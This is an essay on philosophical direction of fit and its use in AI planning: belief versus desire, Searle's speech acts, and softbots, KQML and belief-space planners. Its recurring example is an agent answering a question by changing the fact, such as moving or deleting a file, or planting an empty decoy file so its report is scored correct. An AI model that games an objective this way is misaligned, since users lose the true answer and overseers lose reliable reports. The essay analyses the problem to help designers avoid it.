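# Direction of fit in AI goals: finding out a fact versus bringing it about

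## Belief, desire and a request to find something out

Beliefs and desires both represent the world as being some way, but they differ in what should change when the world doesn't match them. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. Someone who believes the library is open and finds the door locked should drop the belief. Someone who wants the library to be open may go on wanting it, and gets what she wants only if the library opens. The fit of beliefs is called belief-like or "mind-to-world", and the fit of desires is called desire-like or "world-to-mind". The distinction matters for artificial agents because people ask them both to find things out and to bring things about, and a program that searches for ways to reach a goal can treat a request to find something out as a request to bring it about.

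Golden's *Leap Before You Look* (1998) describes PUCCINI, a planner, which is a program that takes a goal and works out a sequence of commands to reach it. PUCCINI supplied plans to the Internet Softbot, a "software robot" that ran commands on Unix computers for a user. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (1994), Etzioni and Weld of the University of Washington explain that the user states what she wants, and the softbot works out how and when to do it.

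Suppose the user asks for the location of a file, aips.tex. The Unix command ls lists the files in a directory, so "ls /papers" shows where aips.tex is only if it is in /papers. Many planners of the time followed a rule, which goes back to the AI researcher Robert Moore, that an agent may run a command for some purpose only if it knows that the command will serve that purpose. Under this rule, the planner must make sure that aips.tex is in /papers before it may list /papers to find it. Either it already knows the file is there and has no need to search, or it can move the file there. Golden remarks that a plan to move aips.tex into /papers "misses the point" when the goal is to find it.

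The remark is one sentence in an argument against the rule, not a report of an accident. PUCCINI drops the rule and instead runs ls and checks the result afterwards. Still, it is surprisingly hard to tell what is wrong with the plan from the plan alone. Golden also considers a softbot that has to compress aips.tex and intends to use a command that compresses everything in /papers. That command also works only if the file is in /papers, but here he allows the softbot either to check with ls that the file is there or to move it there, and moving it is a good step. The move command is the same in both tasks, and the disk ends up the same apart from the compression.

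A user who wants a file compressed has set an achievement goal, a goal of making something true. A user who wants to find a file has set an information goal, a goal of knowing whether something is true or what value it has. An agent commits an inversion of fit when it meets an information goal by changing the fact in question instead of discovering it. The softbot that moved aips.tex would give a true answer, since the file would then be in /papers. But people who ask where a file is generally want to know where it was when they asked, perhaps because they need to know which of several drafts they were last working on. The difficulty is stating an information goal so that a program searching for any way to meet it does not do so by changing the fact.

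### The shopper and the detective

The standard illustration of direction of fit comes from section 32 of *Intention* (1957), where the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man going round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Searle retells the story in a supermarket in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*. The man's wife has written "beans, butter, bacon, and bread" on his list. He fills his cart while the detective takes notes, and when they leave the shop their lists are identical.

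The two lists differ in how a mistake is corrected. Suppose the man buys pork chops when both lists have bacon. The detective's mistake is in his record, which he can fix by changing "bacon" to "pork chops", but the shopper's mistake is in his purchase, so he has to go back for bacon. In Anscombe's own version, the man brings home margarine instead of butter, and she points out how odd it would be if he answered his wife's complaint by changing the word on the list. The shopper's list has desire-like fit and the detective's has belief-like fit. Anscombe did not use the phrase "direction of fit"; Searle attached it to her example. Philosophers disagree about why the mistake is in the record in one case and the purchase in the other, but this section doesn't depend on the explanation.

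Both kinds of list read the same, and when all goes well both match the cart, so neither wording nor accuracy distinguishes them. The difference appears only when the list and the cart don't match and someone has to decide which one to change.

A lazier detective who has written "butter" and then sees margarine in the cart might swap the tubs while the shopper's back is turned. His record would then be accurate and match the receipt, but it would be worthless to the client, who hired him to learn what the shopper buys when nobody interferes. He would be treating his own list as a shopper's list. The softbot that moves aips.tex and then reports its location has done the same thing with a file.

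### Assertions, orders and questions

Searle used the distinction to sort illocutionary acts, the acts people perform in speaking, such as stating, ordering and promising. He names twelve ways in which they differ and bases his classes mainly on three: the point of the act, its direction of fit, and the state of mind the speaker expresses. Assertions belong to a class he calls representatives. Their point is to commit the speaker to something being the case, they express belief, and the words have to fit the world. A rough test for this class is whether the utterance can be called true or false. Orders and requests are directives, which are attempts to get a hearer to do something. They express a want, and the world has to fit the words. Promises have the same direction of fit as orders, but the speaker is the one who undertakes to act. Thanks and apologies have no direction of fit in this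 scheme, because a speaker who apologises for stepping on a toe takes it for granted that the toe was stepped on.

Searle's remaining class, declarations, has both directions of fit at once. When someone with the authority says "You're fired", the statement puts the hearer out of a job. Some declarations are also factual claims. An umpire who calls a runner out may be wrong about what happened at the base, but for the purposes of the game the runner is out. Searle traces this power to institutions such as baseball and the law, where arguments over the facts have to stop somewhere. A softbot has no such authority over the contents of a disk. When it reports that aips.tex is in /papers, it makes an ordinary assertion. If it has just moved the file there, the assertion is true because of the move, not because of the report.

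Searle classes questions as directives in a footnote to his paper, because whoever asks one is trying to get the hearer to perform a speech act. "Where is aips.tex?" amounts to "Tell me where aips.tex is". A request to learn something therefore has two layers with opposite directions of fit. The outer layer is a directive, and the world has to change to fit it, through the hearer giving an answer. The inner layer is the answer, an assertion that has to fit the world.

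Some philosophers resist the analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry, asking who is at the door does not at first seem to have either direction of fit, and treating the question as a disguised imperative is only one response. The imperative reading is natural for software, because a planner receives a request as a goal to carry out.

The same entry contains a comparison that shows what the inner layer requires. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" share the proposition that the door is shut. A speaker uses the first sentence to ask whether it is true, the second to order someone to make it true, and the third to assert it. On a view that several semanticists have developed since the 1950s, the content of a question is a set of propositions, one for each complete answer. The set for "How many doors are shut?" contains the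 propositions that no doors are shut, that one door is shut, that two doors are shut, and so on. Someone giving an order picks one proposition to be made true, while someone asking a question picks none and leaves the facts to determine which is true.

Someone who hears "Is the door shut?", shuts the door and says "Yes" has given a true answer from the right set. The answer alone doesn't show what went wrong, so it is not enough for the inner layer to require a true answer. The answer must also depend on the state of the door when the question was asked. If the door was open then, the answer should have been "No". The door-shutter would have said "Yes" in either case, just as the file-moving softbot would say "/papers" wherever the user had left the file.

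An agent nearly always has to act to find something out, so staying still is no cure for this. In Golden's example, an agent can find out whether a safe's combination is 31-24-15 by dialling it, and if the guess is right the safe opens. Opening the safe changes the world, perhaps in a way that matters to the owner, but it doesn't change the combination, which is the only fact the inner layer protects. The two kinds of goal often arrive in one request. Etzioni and Weld discuss the instruction to send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU (Carnegie Mellon University). Delivering the memos is an achievement goal. Working out which Mitchell the user means is an information goal inside it, and the softbot meets it by looking up all the Mitchells at CMU and, if there are several, asking the user to choose.

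### Agents, objectives and uncertainty

The terms for stating this exactly come from planning and probability theory, and the missing file can illustrate most of them. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. The softbot took in information through commands like ls and internet directories, and it acted by moving files and sending mail. A state is a description of the world at one moment that includes everything relevant to the task. If aips.tex must be in one of four directories, /papers, /drafts, /old or /shared, and nothing else matters, there are four possible states. The file's location is a fluent, a property of the world that can change over time.

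An action is something the agent can do. It may change the state, as moving the file does, or bring in information, as ls does, or both. Golden's planning language labels effects that change the world "cause" and effects that only give the agent information about it "observe". A plan is a sequence of actions, in which later steps may depend on what earlier ones find. For example, a plan might list /papers and then, if the file is not there, list /drafts. An objective is the goal condition, reward or loss used to select an agent's behaviour, such as "the file ends up compressed" or "lose one point for every command". An optimizer is a procedure that searches for the behaviour that best meets the objective.

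Older planners treated any fact missing from their model as false. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) contrasts them with planners that treat a missing fact as unknown, so that the agent must sense it. What is unknown can be represented with a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. If the softbot had no clue where the file was, its belief state would put a probability of 1/4 on each of the four directories. In this technical sense, an agent knows where the file is when its belief state puts all the probability on the right directory.

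Entropy measures how uncertain a belief state is, in bits. For a belief state that gives each state s the probability b(s), it is

H(b) = −Σ b(s) log₂ b(s),

where the sum runs over all the states. Four equally likely directories give 2 bits. Suppose the agent lists /papers. With probability 1/4 the file is there, and the entropy falls to zero. With probability 3/4 it is not, and three equally likely directories remain, which is about 1.58 bits. The average after one listing is about 1.19 bits, so the listing removes about 0.81 bits of uncertainty on average. Three listings always suffice, since a file that is in none of the first three directories must be in the fourth, and the average number needed is 2.25.

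Entropy seems a natural way to express an information goal: finish with zero entropy about where aips.tex is, using as few commands as possible. But an agent can meet this goal in fewer commands by moving the file than by searching for it. Unix commands accept patterns in place of exact locations, so a single command can move a file of that name into /papers from whichever of the other three directories holds it. If the file was already in /papers, it stays there. The agent doesn't need to know where the file was or look afterwards. All four starting states lead to the same state after the command, and a belief state that takes account of the command puts probability 1 on /papers.

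Planning researchers call a plan of this sort conformant. *Planning with Incomplete Information* (2000) uses the term for plans that reach the goal from every possible starting state without feedback from sensors. This is useful for an achievement goal. If the user wants the file in /papers, a plan that gets it there without anyone having to look for it is a good plan.

An optimizer that compares the two plans under the entropy objective selects the move, which takes 1 command against an average of 2.25. This is not an error, because the final belief state is certain and correct, which is all the objective requires. The inner layer of the question, the requirement that the answer be changed to match the fact, is missing from the objective, and the optimizer has no other source for it. A higher penalty for moving files than for listing them would reverse the ranking, but only because of the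 penalties, and the ranking could reverse again if a less penalized way of changing the fact became available. A system that learns from reward has the same problem if the reward comes from comparing its answer with the disk afterwards, since both plans then score as correct.

Golden's own notation shows how easily the layers run together. In his planner's language the goal "satisfy(P)" stands for achieving P "by whatever means possible", with the further condition that the agent know P to be true at the end. The same "satisfy", with a variable where the truth value would go, serves for finding out whether or not a file is in a directory. Taken at its word, that version would accept a plan that puts the file in the directory and so settles the matter. (The language also has an annotation, "initially", for questions about how things stood when the user set the goal.)

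Etzioni and Weld saw a related danger in the softbot. Their planner was sound, meaning that, given certain assumptions, any plan it produced would reach the goal. They warned that this was not enough, because plans that reach the same goal may have different side effects. Told to bring disk use below 90%, the softbot might delete irreplaceable files without backing them up. The user does want the free space and gets it, but the harm falls on something the goal leaves out. With aips.tex, the plan spoils what the user asked about. A backup would bring back the deleted files, but a copy of aips.tex would not help, because the file is undamaged. The user needed to know where it had been, and the disk no longer has a record of that.

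## What makes the two directions different

The story of the shopper and the detective doesn't explain why a mismatch calls for changing the detective's record but the shopper's cart. Philosophers have mostly given one of three explanations: one side ought to change, one side tends to change, or the person takes one side as given and adjusts the other. Each could serve as a definition of direction of fit. Anyone building a softbot would want a definition that separates searching for aips.tex from moving it to /papers and reporting that it is there.

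### A fault in the belief or in the world

The best-known wording of the normative account is in Mark Platts's *Ways of Meaning* (1979), quoted in Law's *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* (2007). Platts holds that falsity is a decisive failing in a belief, so people should discard false beliefs. An unfulfilled desire has not failed in this way, and "the world, crudely, should be changed to fit with our desires". Searle says much the same in terms of whether the mental state or the world is responsible for fitting the other.

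Platts's claim that the world, "crudely", should change to fit our desires is hard to defend. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, considers someone who wants to commit a murder out of curiosity. There is no moral sense in which the world should change to suit that desire. Perhaps "should" means only that the person has a reason to act, but then Platts would need every desire to supply a decisive reason, which is also too strong a claim. A false belief, by contrast, is mistaken whatever it is about, however useful or comforting it may be.

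Frost's second complaint is about who is meant to comply. Someone who can no longer get into last year's jeans is being petulant if she protests that the jeans ought to fit, because jeans cannot notice that they are too small and do something about it. People can notice such things, so Frost argues that both demands really fall on a person, who has to keep her beliefs in line with the facts and do what she set out to do. On this view, the shopper who brings home margarine is the one at fault.

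Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, keeps the account normative but words it differently. According to Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, Gregory defines a state as a desire that P if, when P is false, the state gives its holder a subjective reason to make P true. A subjective reason is roughly a reason from the agent's own point of view, and it may be a bad one. The would-be murderer can therefore have such a reason even if nobody should be murdered. The reason also applies to the person who has the desire, so the account doesn't require anything of the jeans or the margarine.

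Frost doubts that any appeal to reasons can explain direction of fit. An account based on reasons relies on the difference between reasons for believing and reasons for acting, and someone who already understands that difference doesn't need direction of fit to explain it. The objection seems right if the aim is to explain the difference between practical and theoretical thought from scratch, but it is less damaging if the aim is only to sort states into beliefs and desires, which people can do with an everyday grasp of the two kinds of reason.

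After considering moral, evaluative and evolutionary norms, Frost finds that the most plausible candidate is a bare standard of correctness. A belief is correct if it matches its object, whereas with an intention, what the person does is correct if it matches the intention. This norm is weak because a person may have good reason to break it. For example, a pianist might play Beethoven's Hammerklavier sonata incorrectly to make her friends laugh.

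Even this standard applies differently on the two sides. Anscombe describes a man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He never buys any, so there is no purchase to call correct or incorrect. The practical standard applies to things people are actually doing, such as shopping, whereas every belief can be assessed as true or false. Frost concludes that no single relation points one way for belief and the other way for desire.

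Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, raise two further objections to defining the difference by a norm that a belief should be held only if it is true, while a desire may be held even if it is unsatisfied. First, the belief that it will rain is true in exactly the circumstances in which the desire that it rain is satisfied, so a definition that uses the words "true" and "satisfied" assumes the distinction it was meant to explain. Second, murder is wrong because of facts about the killing, and Sobel and Copp think that beliefs should likewise track the world because of what beliefs are. On this view, the norm follows from the difference between belief and desire, so it cannot be what makes them different.

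*Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* calls their verdict premature. It recommends the normative reading to Humeans, who hold that a belief never moves anyone to act without a separate desire. The drawback for Humeans is that Kantians, their traditional opponents, can accept it too.

### Beliefs that give way and desires that persist

Michael Smith, a leading Humean, wanted a definition of direction of fit with no "ought" in it. Law explains that Smith meant to use it in an analysis of normative judgement, which a normative definition would have made circular. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith proposes that a belief that p tends to disappear when its holder has a perception with the content that not-p, whereas a desire that p tends to persist and disposes its holder to bring p about. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge stops believing it when she sees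 an empty shelf, but if she wants milk in the fridge, she goes on wanting it and may go to the shop.

Sobel and Copp offer cases in which beliefs persist despite contrary appearances. Fred stays sure it won't rain even though he sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain. Jim believes that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance will change his mind. It would be odd to say that Fred and Jim only wish these things were so. Some desires, on the other hand, disappear when the world doesn't match them. Sue supports the San Francisco 49ers until they start losing, then stops caring whether they win. Law adds an example from the economist Amartya Sen, who reported that Indian women rated their health better than men did, although the women were no healthier. Sen suggested that the women had adapted to knowing they were less likely to get care, and Law takes this as a case of a desire that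 disappeared because it was not going to be met.

Law considers a reply on Smith's behalf, that Smith says only "tends to", and a tendency need not always show itself. Sugar tends to dissolve in water, even though a spoonful may sit undissolved in a glass that is already saturated. Perhaps Fred's belief also has the tendency to give way, and something interferes. Law answers with the Müller-Lyer illusion. He draws two lines of equal length on a board, checks them with a metre stick and adds the arrowheads, which make the lines look unequal. He still believes that they are equal, and sees no reason to suppose that the belief has even a suppressed tendency to disappear.

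A defender of Smith could insist that the metre stick is the interference, but she would then have to say what counts as interference in general. The obvious answer is that the person believes the appearance to be misleading, which explains belief by means of belief. Sobel and Copp think that any such account will be circular in this way. A definition that used the phrase "perceives *that* the road is wet" would also be circular, because the phrase implies that the person believes the road is wet. Smith avoids this second circle by speaking of a perception *with the content* that not-p, which a person can have while knowing it to be an illusion. This is also why the counterexamples work, since experienced drivers see what look like puddles on a hot, dry road and have no tendency to think the road is wet.

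They try two solutions. The first requires that the person treat the perception as evidence that not-p, but to treat something as evidence is to have a belief about it. The second leaves the new state unspecified and defines a belief as whatever tends to disappear when some state with the content that not-p arrives. But this definition wrongly counts some intentions and desires as beliefs. A new desire not to visit Paris tends to drive out an intention to visit, and settled contentment with never having seen Paris tends to drive out the desire to see it.

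Frost notes that Smith's definition of desire has two parts, persisting despite contrary perceptions and disposing the holder to act, and that nothing ties them together. A state might give way to contrary perceptions and still move its holder to act while it lasted. Philosophers call states that combine the roles of belief and desire "besires", and Smith's definition does not rule them out. In a footnote, Smith recommends that philosophers discuss patterns of dispositions directly, because talk of direction of fit is often too loose.

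Sobel and Copp also think that if beliefs and desires differ in what they do, they differ in many ways, such as in the inferences they enter into. Milliken (2008), in *In a Fitter Direction*, goes further and would abandon the metaphor, because it leads philosophers to look for one fundamental contrast that they are unlikely to find.

Frost finds a simpler causal idea in the work of David Velleman, that facts cause beliefs, while choices cause the facts they represent. This is too crude as a definition, though it seems to fit the missing file, whose location ought to cause the report. Someone's belief that she is a failure may help to make her one without turning into a desire to fail, and next week's weather does not cause today's belief about it. Velleman himself says that mechanisms that track the truth regulate beliefs, whether or not the fact itself is among the causes. This covers forecasts,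 but it relies on the word "track" to draw the distinction that direction of fit was meant to explain.

### Taking one side as given

In "Direction of Fit" (1992), Lloyd Humberstone looks for the difference in what people intend concerning their own beliefs and desires. Write Bp for "she believes that p", Wp for "she wants it to be the case that p", and ¬ for "not", and read the slash as "given that". In Frost's presentation, the intention that goes with belief is

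Intend(¬Bp / ¬p)

and the intention that goes with desire is

Intend(p / Wp).

Finding out a fact involves the intention not to believe that p, given that p is false. The fact is held fixed, and the person adjusts her belief. Bringing a fact about involves the intention that p be so, given that she wants it. Her desire is held fixed, and she adjusts the fact. For example, when finding out whether the file aips.tex is in /papers, she intends not to believe that it is there, given that it isn't. When bringing it about, she intends that the file be there, given that she wants it there.

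The slash cannot be the ordinary "if" of logic. "If p is false, she doesn't believe it" is logically equivalent to "if she believes p, then p is true", which has the same form as "if she wants p, then p is true". Each rules out only the situation in which she has the attitude and p is false. Someone whose only aim was to keep the first sentence true could do so by dropping the belief or by making p true, and the direction of fit would be gone. A conditional intention, by contrast, is about what to do in a given situation, and changing the situation is not a way of carrying it out. The lazy detective who put butter in the cart to match his notes kept the plain "if" sentence true, but he did not carry out the conditional intention, which requires him to write "margarine" when there is margarine in the cart.

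The word "intend" is a problem for Humberstone's analysis because people have desires they disown. Someone appalled by her own wish to commit a murder does not intend the murder, even conditionally. Humberstone accepts that "intend" is too strong for such cases, but Frost complains that he never supplies a better word. Gregory also argues that the analysis runs into a problem like the standard objection to Smith's. The analysis is also circular, because it explains both directions of fit in terms of intention, which itself has desire-like fit. Humberstone admits this, although he defends himself against one version of the charge.

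Frost suggests replacing "Intend" with "Standard", so that the conditionals state norms rather than describe anyone's intentions. This would remove the circularity, but it would also make Humberstone's account normative, so Frost's objections to normative accounts would apply to it.

### States with both directions of fit

These definitions suggest that a state has one direction of fit or the other. Humeans rely on this when they argue that no belief could move someone to act by itself, since it would then need a desire's direction of fit as well. Law argues that a single state can have both. If someone offers you a lot of money to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you manage it, your evidence gives you a reason to drop the belief and the money gives you a reason to keep it. These are different kinds of reason, so there is no contradiction in having both.

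The example doesn't show as much as Law wants. The money is a reason to keep a false belief, but not to find pixies and make them march, as desire-like fit would require. Still, Law is right more generally that different kinds of norms can govern a single state, and neither Platts's nor Smith's definition rules this out.

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) starts from a grocery list, which a shopper can use either as an instruction or as an inventory. She then proposes a harder case, representations that "face both these ways at once", and names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

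*Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* summarises Ruth Millikan's theory, in which the direction of fit depends on the jobs of whatever produces a sign and whatever uses it. The producer of a descriptive sign has the job of making it match some state of affairs, so that the user can do its own job. The user of a directive sign has the job of making the world match the sign. A pushmi-pullyu representation involves both jobs, and Millikan thinks the most primitive mental representations, which humans share with other animals, are of this kind.

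When a hen finds food, she calls, and her chicks come running. The call both indicates that there is food and brings the chicks to it. These two directions don't conflict, because they fail in different ways. If there is no food, the call is at fault, and if there is food but the chicks stay where they are, their behavior is at fault. So we can still tell which side should change in any particular mismatch, even though we can't label the call itself as belief-like or desire-like.

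Simple machines contain many signals like this. When a robot vacuum cleaner's bumper is pressed, a single signal may both register an obstacle and turn the wheels, with no separate record of the obstacle or goal of avoiding it. Neither "belief" nor "desire" would be a correct label for that signal.

Philosophers dispute how far the problem spreads. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if theories that explain meaning by biological function count simple representations as pushmi-pullyu (both describing and directing), they must count all representations that way, which removes much of the point of the category. A possible response is that this is a problem for those theories of meaning, not for the idea that some signals both describe and direct.

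More sophisticated states can also combine the two directions. Grano (2026), in *Direction of fit and the grammar of attitude reports*, observes that "Ann has good reason to hope that she will be a doctor" can mean that she is likely to become one, as it would with "believe" in place of "hope". "Ann has good reason to want to be a doctor" cannot mean that. Yet hopes are like desires in that events fulfil them, and it sounds wrong to call a hope "correct". Gregory later came to think that desires are a sort of belief, and that to desire to do something is to believe that one has normative reason to do it (quoted in the blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 43*, 2018). If he is right, a desire has to match the facts about what there is reason to do, and it also moves its holder to change other facts.

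### What a designer would have to supply

A designer who adopts the normative account needs a standard, set from outside the program, for when the program's answers are correct. Grano discusses an unusually exact one by the linguist Friederike Moltmann. By this standard, a belief is correct in a given world exactly when that world makes it true, and an action in response to a request is correct exactly when it satisfies the request. Grano asks whether Moltmann's version overcomes the linguist Donka Farkas's 1992 objection that the idea of direction of fit was not precise enough to use.

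The softbot meets both conditions, and its report is true once it has moved aips.tex. Whether it did what the user asked depends on the purpose of the request, which the definition leaves to the designer. Frost points out that a detective's task is to investigate and record, so mistakes in his record will usually come with mistakes in his investigation. A designer therefore has to set a standard for the investigation as well as for the record, and it must rule out swapping the tubs. The designer must also give the program some incentive to meet the standard, because setting a standard doesn't ensure that the program meets it, just as a sonata's score doesn't oblige anyone to play it correctly.

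Smith's account gives the designer a behavioural test. Suppose the softbot has worked out that aips.tex is in /papers, and a tester shows it a listing of /papers without the file. The program should withdraw its conclusion and look elsewhere if it treats the conclusion as a belief, but put the file in /papers if it treats it as a goal. The tester doesn't need a non-circular definition of belief, so much of Sobel and Copp's argument doesn't affect the test. The stubborn cases do, because a program that takes the listing to be out of date may do neither, just as Fred is unmoved by the clouds. The tester therefore has to know which observations the program treats as reliable.

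If the softbot moves the file before forming its conclusion, an accurate listing will match the conclusion, and the test will have no mismatch to use. The test also assumes that the program has something like separate beliefs and goals, and *Direction of Fit*, a forum post, questions how far we should expect that of AI systems.

Humberstone's account can be turned into a rule about what a program may vary. A program with an information goal must take the fact as given and make its report match it, while a program with an achievement goal must take the request as given and make the fact match it. The objections to Humberstone's account mostly concern the word "intend", which a designer can drop because she can impose the conditional on a program that has no intentions about its own states.

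Suppose the softbot loses one point for a wrong report. If we check the report against the file's final location, moving the file is still the better choice. If we instead check it against the file's original location, which could be any of the four directories, a softbot that searches is right in all four cases. One that moves the file and reports "/papers" is right in only one, so it loses 3/4 of a point on average.

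A softbot that runs no commands and guesses "/papers" also loses 3/4 of a point, but it avoids the penalty for the move. Under this scoring, moving the file is worse than guessing, so the optimizer won't choose it. A full search takes 2.25 commands on average, so it beats guessing as long as the penalty per command is less than a third of a point. If the penalty is higher, the softbot will guess, and its answer will be unreliable, but the file will still be where the user left it.

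The rule works only if the designer holds fixed the same fact that the scoring checks. Suppose she forbids the softbot from moving the user's file, but scores its report by looking for any file called aips.tex in the directory it names. The softbot can then leave the user's file alone, create an empty aips.tex in /papers, and report "/papers", which will be scored as correct.

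## How an agent answers a question by changing the world

When one program asks another to find something out, the receiving program usually turns the message into a goal, and a planner or learner then looks for behaviour that meets the goal. Even if the message distinguishes between asking whether something is true and ordering that it be made true, that distinction can be lost when the message becomes a goal.

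### Labels for asking and achieving

In the early 1990s, a working group in the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a project backed by the US defence research agency DARPA, designed the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) so that independent programs could exchange requests and information. Finin, Weber and colleagues (1993), in *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language plus example agent policies and architectures*, call each message a "performative", a term they borrow from speech act theory. A message consists of some content, such as a sentence about a motor, and a label for what the sender is doing with that content.

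A sender uses the label "ask-if" to find out whether a message's content matches anything in the receiver's knowledge base, its store of sentences, and "achieve" to request that the receiver try to make the content true. In an example from *A Proposal for a new KQML Specification* (Labrou and Finin, 1997), agent A sends agent B an "achieve" message with the content torque(motor1,5), and B sets the motor's torque to 5. If A had used "ask-if" with the same content, it would have been asking whether the torque was already 5. B must also reply to a question, but may carry out an "achieve" message without reporting back.

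Labrou and Finin noticed that B could always "achieve" a sentence by adding it to its own knowledge base. This would mix up the two directions of fit, much as Anscombe's shopper would if he changed "butter" to "margarine" on his list. They say that "achieve" makes sense when the knowledge base represents the real world and some action in that world makes the sentence true. They provide a separate label, "insert", for a sender who only wants a sentence added to the knowledge base.

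KQML has no matching rule against answering a question by acting on the motor. Finin and colleagues define a message by what it implies about the sender, which leaves the receiver free to choose an action that suits its other work. So "ask-if" expresses what the sender, A, wants to know without limiting what the receiver, B, may do to find out. Suppose B controls the motor but has no working sensor for its torque. B could set the torque to 5, record this in its knowledge base and reply with a "tell" message containing torque(motor1,5). This reply would be valid because "tell" requires only that the sentence be in B's knowledge base. In Labrou and Finin's example, B sends a message of this form after obeying an "achieve", and the message doesn't show whether B read the torque or set it.

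Two other features of the language don't help. An agent has to advertise which requests it will process before other agents may send them, so B could accept questions about the torque and refuse orders to change it. But B's own methods of answering A's questions could still change the torque. The second feature is an "unachieve" message, which asks the receiver to undo an earlier "achieve". Labrou and Finin point out that A can send one without knowing the previous setting. B does need to know that setting, though, and couldn't restore it if it had set the torque without reading it first.

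### Knowing whether p at the end of the plan

Finin and colleagues sort the sentences in an agent's knowledge base into beliefs, which encode information about the agent and its surroundings, and goals, which encode states that the agent will act to bring about. So when agent B receives a question it cannot answer from its beliefs, it has to turn the question into a goal, and the obvious goal is to know the answer.

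Bonet and Geffner (2000), in *Planning with Incomplete Information as Heuristic Search in Belief Space*, give this goal a precise form. In their simplest version, a belief state has no probabilities and is just the set b of states the agent considers possible. An action a turns b into

b_a = {s : s can result from doing a in some state in b}.

If the agent then observes o, it keeps only the states that fit the observation:

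b_a^o = {s in b_a : doing a and ending in s produces o}.

The agent knows whether p when its belief state contains only states in which p is true, or only states in which p is false. Either kind of belief state satisfies the planner's goal.

Suppose an agent doesn't know whether a door is open or shut, so its belief state is {open, shut}. If it looks at the door, it rules out one possibility and is left with {open} or {shut}. If it pushes the door closed without looking, the door is shut either way and it is left with {shut}. Either result meets the goal, so the planner accepts both plans. The request loses its belief-like direction of fit here because the belief state covers only how things may be now, and doesn't record whether an observation or a push narrowed it.

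Bonet and Geffner remark in a footnote that one way to find out whether p is true is to set it to a given value. To prevent this, they propose a goal that refers to a copy of p that no action can change.

The same thing can happen with knowledge about many files at once. XII, the planner that Golden and colleagues described in 1994, kept a record of where its information was complete. After listing /tex with the command "ls -a", it recorded which files were in the directory and that there were no others. XII could also make complete information a goal. When asked to print every file in /papers, it would list the directory and then print each file it found. But Golden and colleagues also observe that deleting all the files in /tex gives complete information about its contents, whatever information the agent had before. Deletion would therefore meet a goal that required only complete information.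 With /papers, it would also make the printing job easier, since no files would be left to print.

PUCCINI, the later planner in which Golden discussed aips.tex, has one step that it can only carry out by observing. This is when it checks afterwards whether a condition held, because observation is "the only way to obtain information about the past". If the softbot lists /papers in the hope that a file is there, moving the file in afterwards won't make the earlier listing a success. The planner needs this rule for its own plans to work, since the result of the action already depends on how things stood. When a user asks where a file is, she depends on its earlier location, but the planner doesn't model her, and no later step in its plan need depend on that location.

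### A file in one of 16 directories

Suppose the file search is larger, and aips.tex is equally likely to be in any of 16 directories, including /papers. The agent then starts with 4 bits of uncertainty about the file's location.

Listing a directory costs one command. If m directories remain, the listing finds the file with probability 1/m, and otherwise the agent goes on with m − 1 directories. The expected number of commands is therefore

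V(m) = 1 + ((m − 1)/m) × V(m − 1), with V(1) = 0,

since an agent with one directory left doesn't need to look in it. This gives V(2) = 1, V(3) = 1.67 and V(4) = 2.25, and eventually V(16) = 135/16, or about 8.44. In the worst case the agent needs 15 listings.

Moving the file into /papers still takes one command, however many directories there are. In Bonet and Geffner's scheme, an agent may safely use an action only if it is applicable in every state the agent considers possible. A command to move the file out of /drafts would fail this test, but one that uses a pattern to cover all the directories would pass.

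Suppose the objective is to minimise the final entropy plus a penalty c for each command. Both plans finish with zero entropy, so searching adds an average penalty of 8.44c and moving adds c. The planner will therefore move the file for any c above zero. If c is zero, the plans tie, and the objective still gives no reason to prefer the search.

The table adds a third plan, deleting the file, which also settles where it is, since the answer is then "nowhere".

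| Plan | Average number of commands | Uncertainty about where the file is now | Uncertainty about where it was when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| List directories until the location is known | 8.44 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Move the file to /papers | 1 | 0 bits | 4 bits |
| Delete the file | 1 | 0 bits | 4 bits |

The objective uses the two middle columns, but the user's question was about the last.

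The harder the question, the more commands the agent saves by moving the file instead of searching for it. For n equally likely directories, a search takes (n + 1)/2 − 1/n commands on average, which is about 50.5 for 100 directories, while the move still takes one. Suppose a designer adds a penalty of 10 commands for moving files, so that the move counts as 11. With 16 directories the agent searches, because 8.44 is less than 11. With 32 directories a search takes about 16.5 commands, so the agent moves the file. A designer who tested the program only on the smaller disk would conclude that the penalty worked.

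If an agent with this objective moves the file, it will do so at the start rather than after searching for a while. Each failed listing shortens the remaining search, but moving the file always takes the same effort, so moving it saves the most effort at the start, when the agent knows least. A designer should therefore not expect to see a few honest-looking listings first as a warning.

### When it is right to force the fact

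This is an example of conformant planning, a legitimate method in which the agent makes a plan that works whatever the facts are. Smith and Weld (1998), in *Conformant Graphplan*, contrast it with contingency planning, in which the agent uses its sensors and chooses later steps based on what it finds. Contingency planning makes sense when looking is easy and acting is difficult or dangerous. When looking is difficult or impossible, a conformant plan may be the best or only option.

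Nobody would object to their examples. It may be hard to tell whether a work surface is clean or an instrument is sterile, but easy to clean the surface or sterilise the instrument. Smith and Weld describe this as "forcing propositions into known states". Likewise, a doctor who can't tell which of several diseases a patient has may look for a combination of drugs that treats all of them without interacting badly.

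Their planner, Conformant Graphplan, works out separately what could happen in each possible world and accepts a plan only if it reaches the goal in all of them. They illustrate it with an old puzzle known as "the bomb in the toilet". One of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in the toilet disarms it. The plan is to dunk both. If dunking a package clogs the toilet and prevents further dunking, no plan works, because the agent can dunk only one package and has no way of knowing which one contains the bomb.

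When the plan works, the agent knows that the bomb is disarmed but not which package it is in. This fully achieves the goal of someone who wants to be safe. A detective who wanted to know which package the bomb was in, perhaps to trace the sender, would still have the original one bit of uncertainty.

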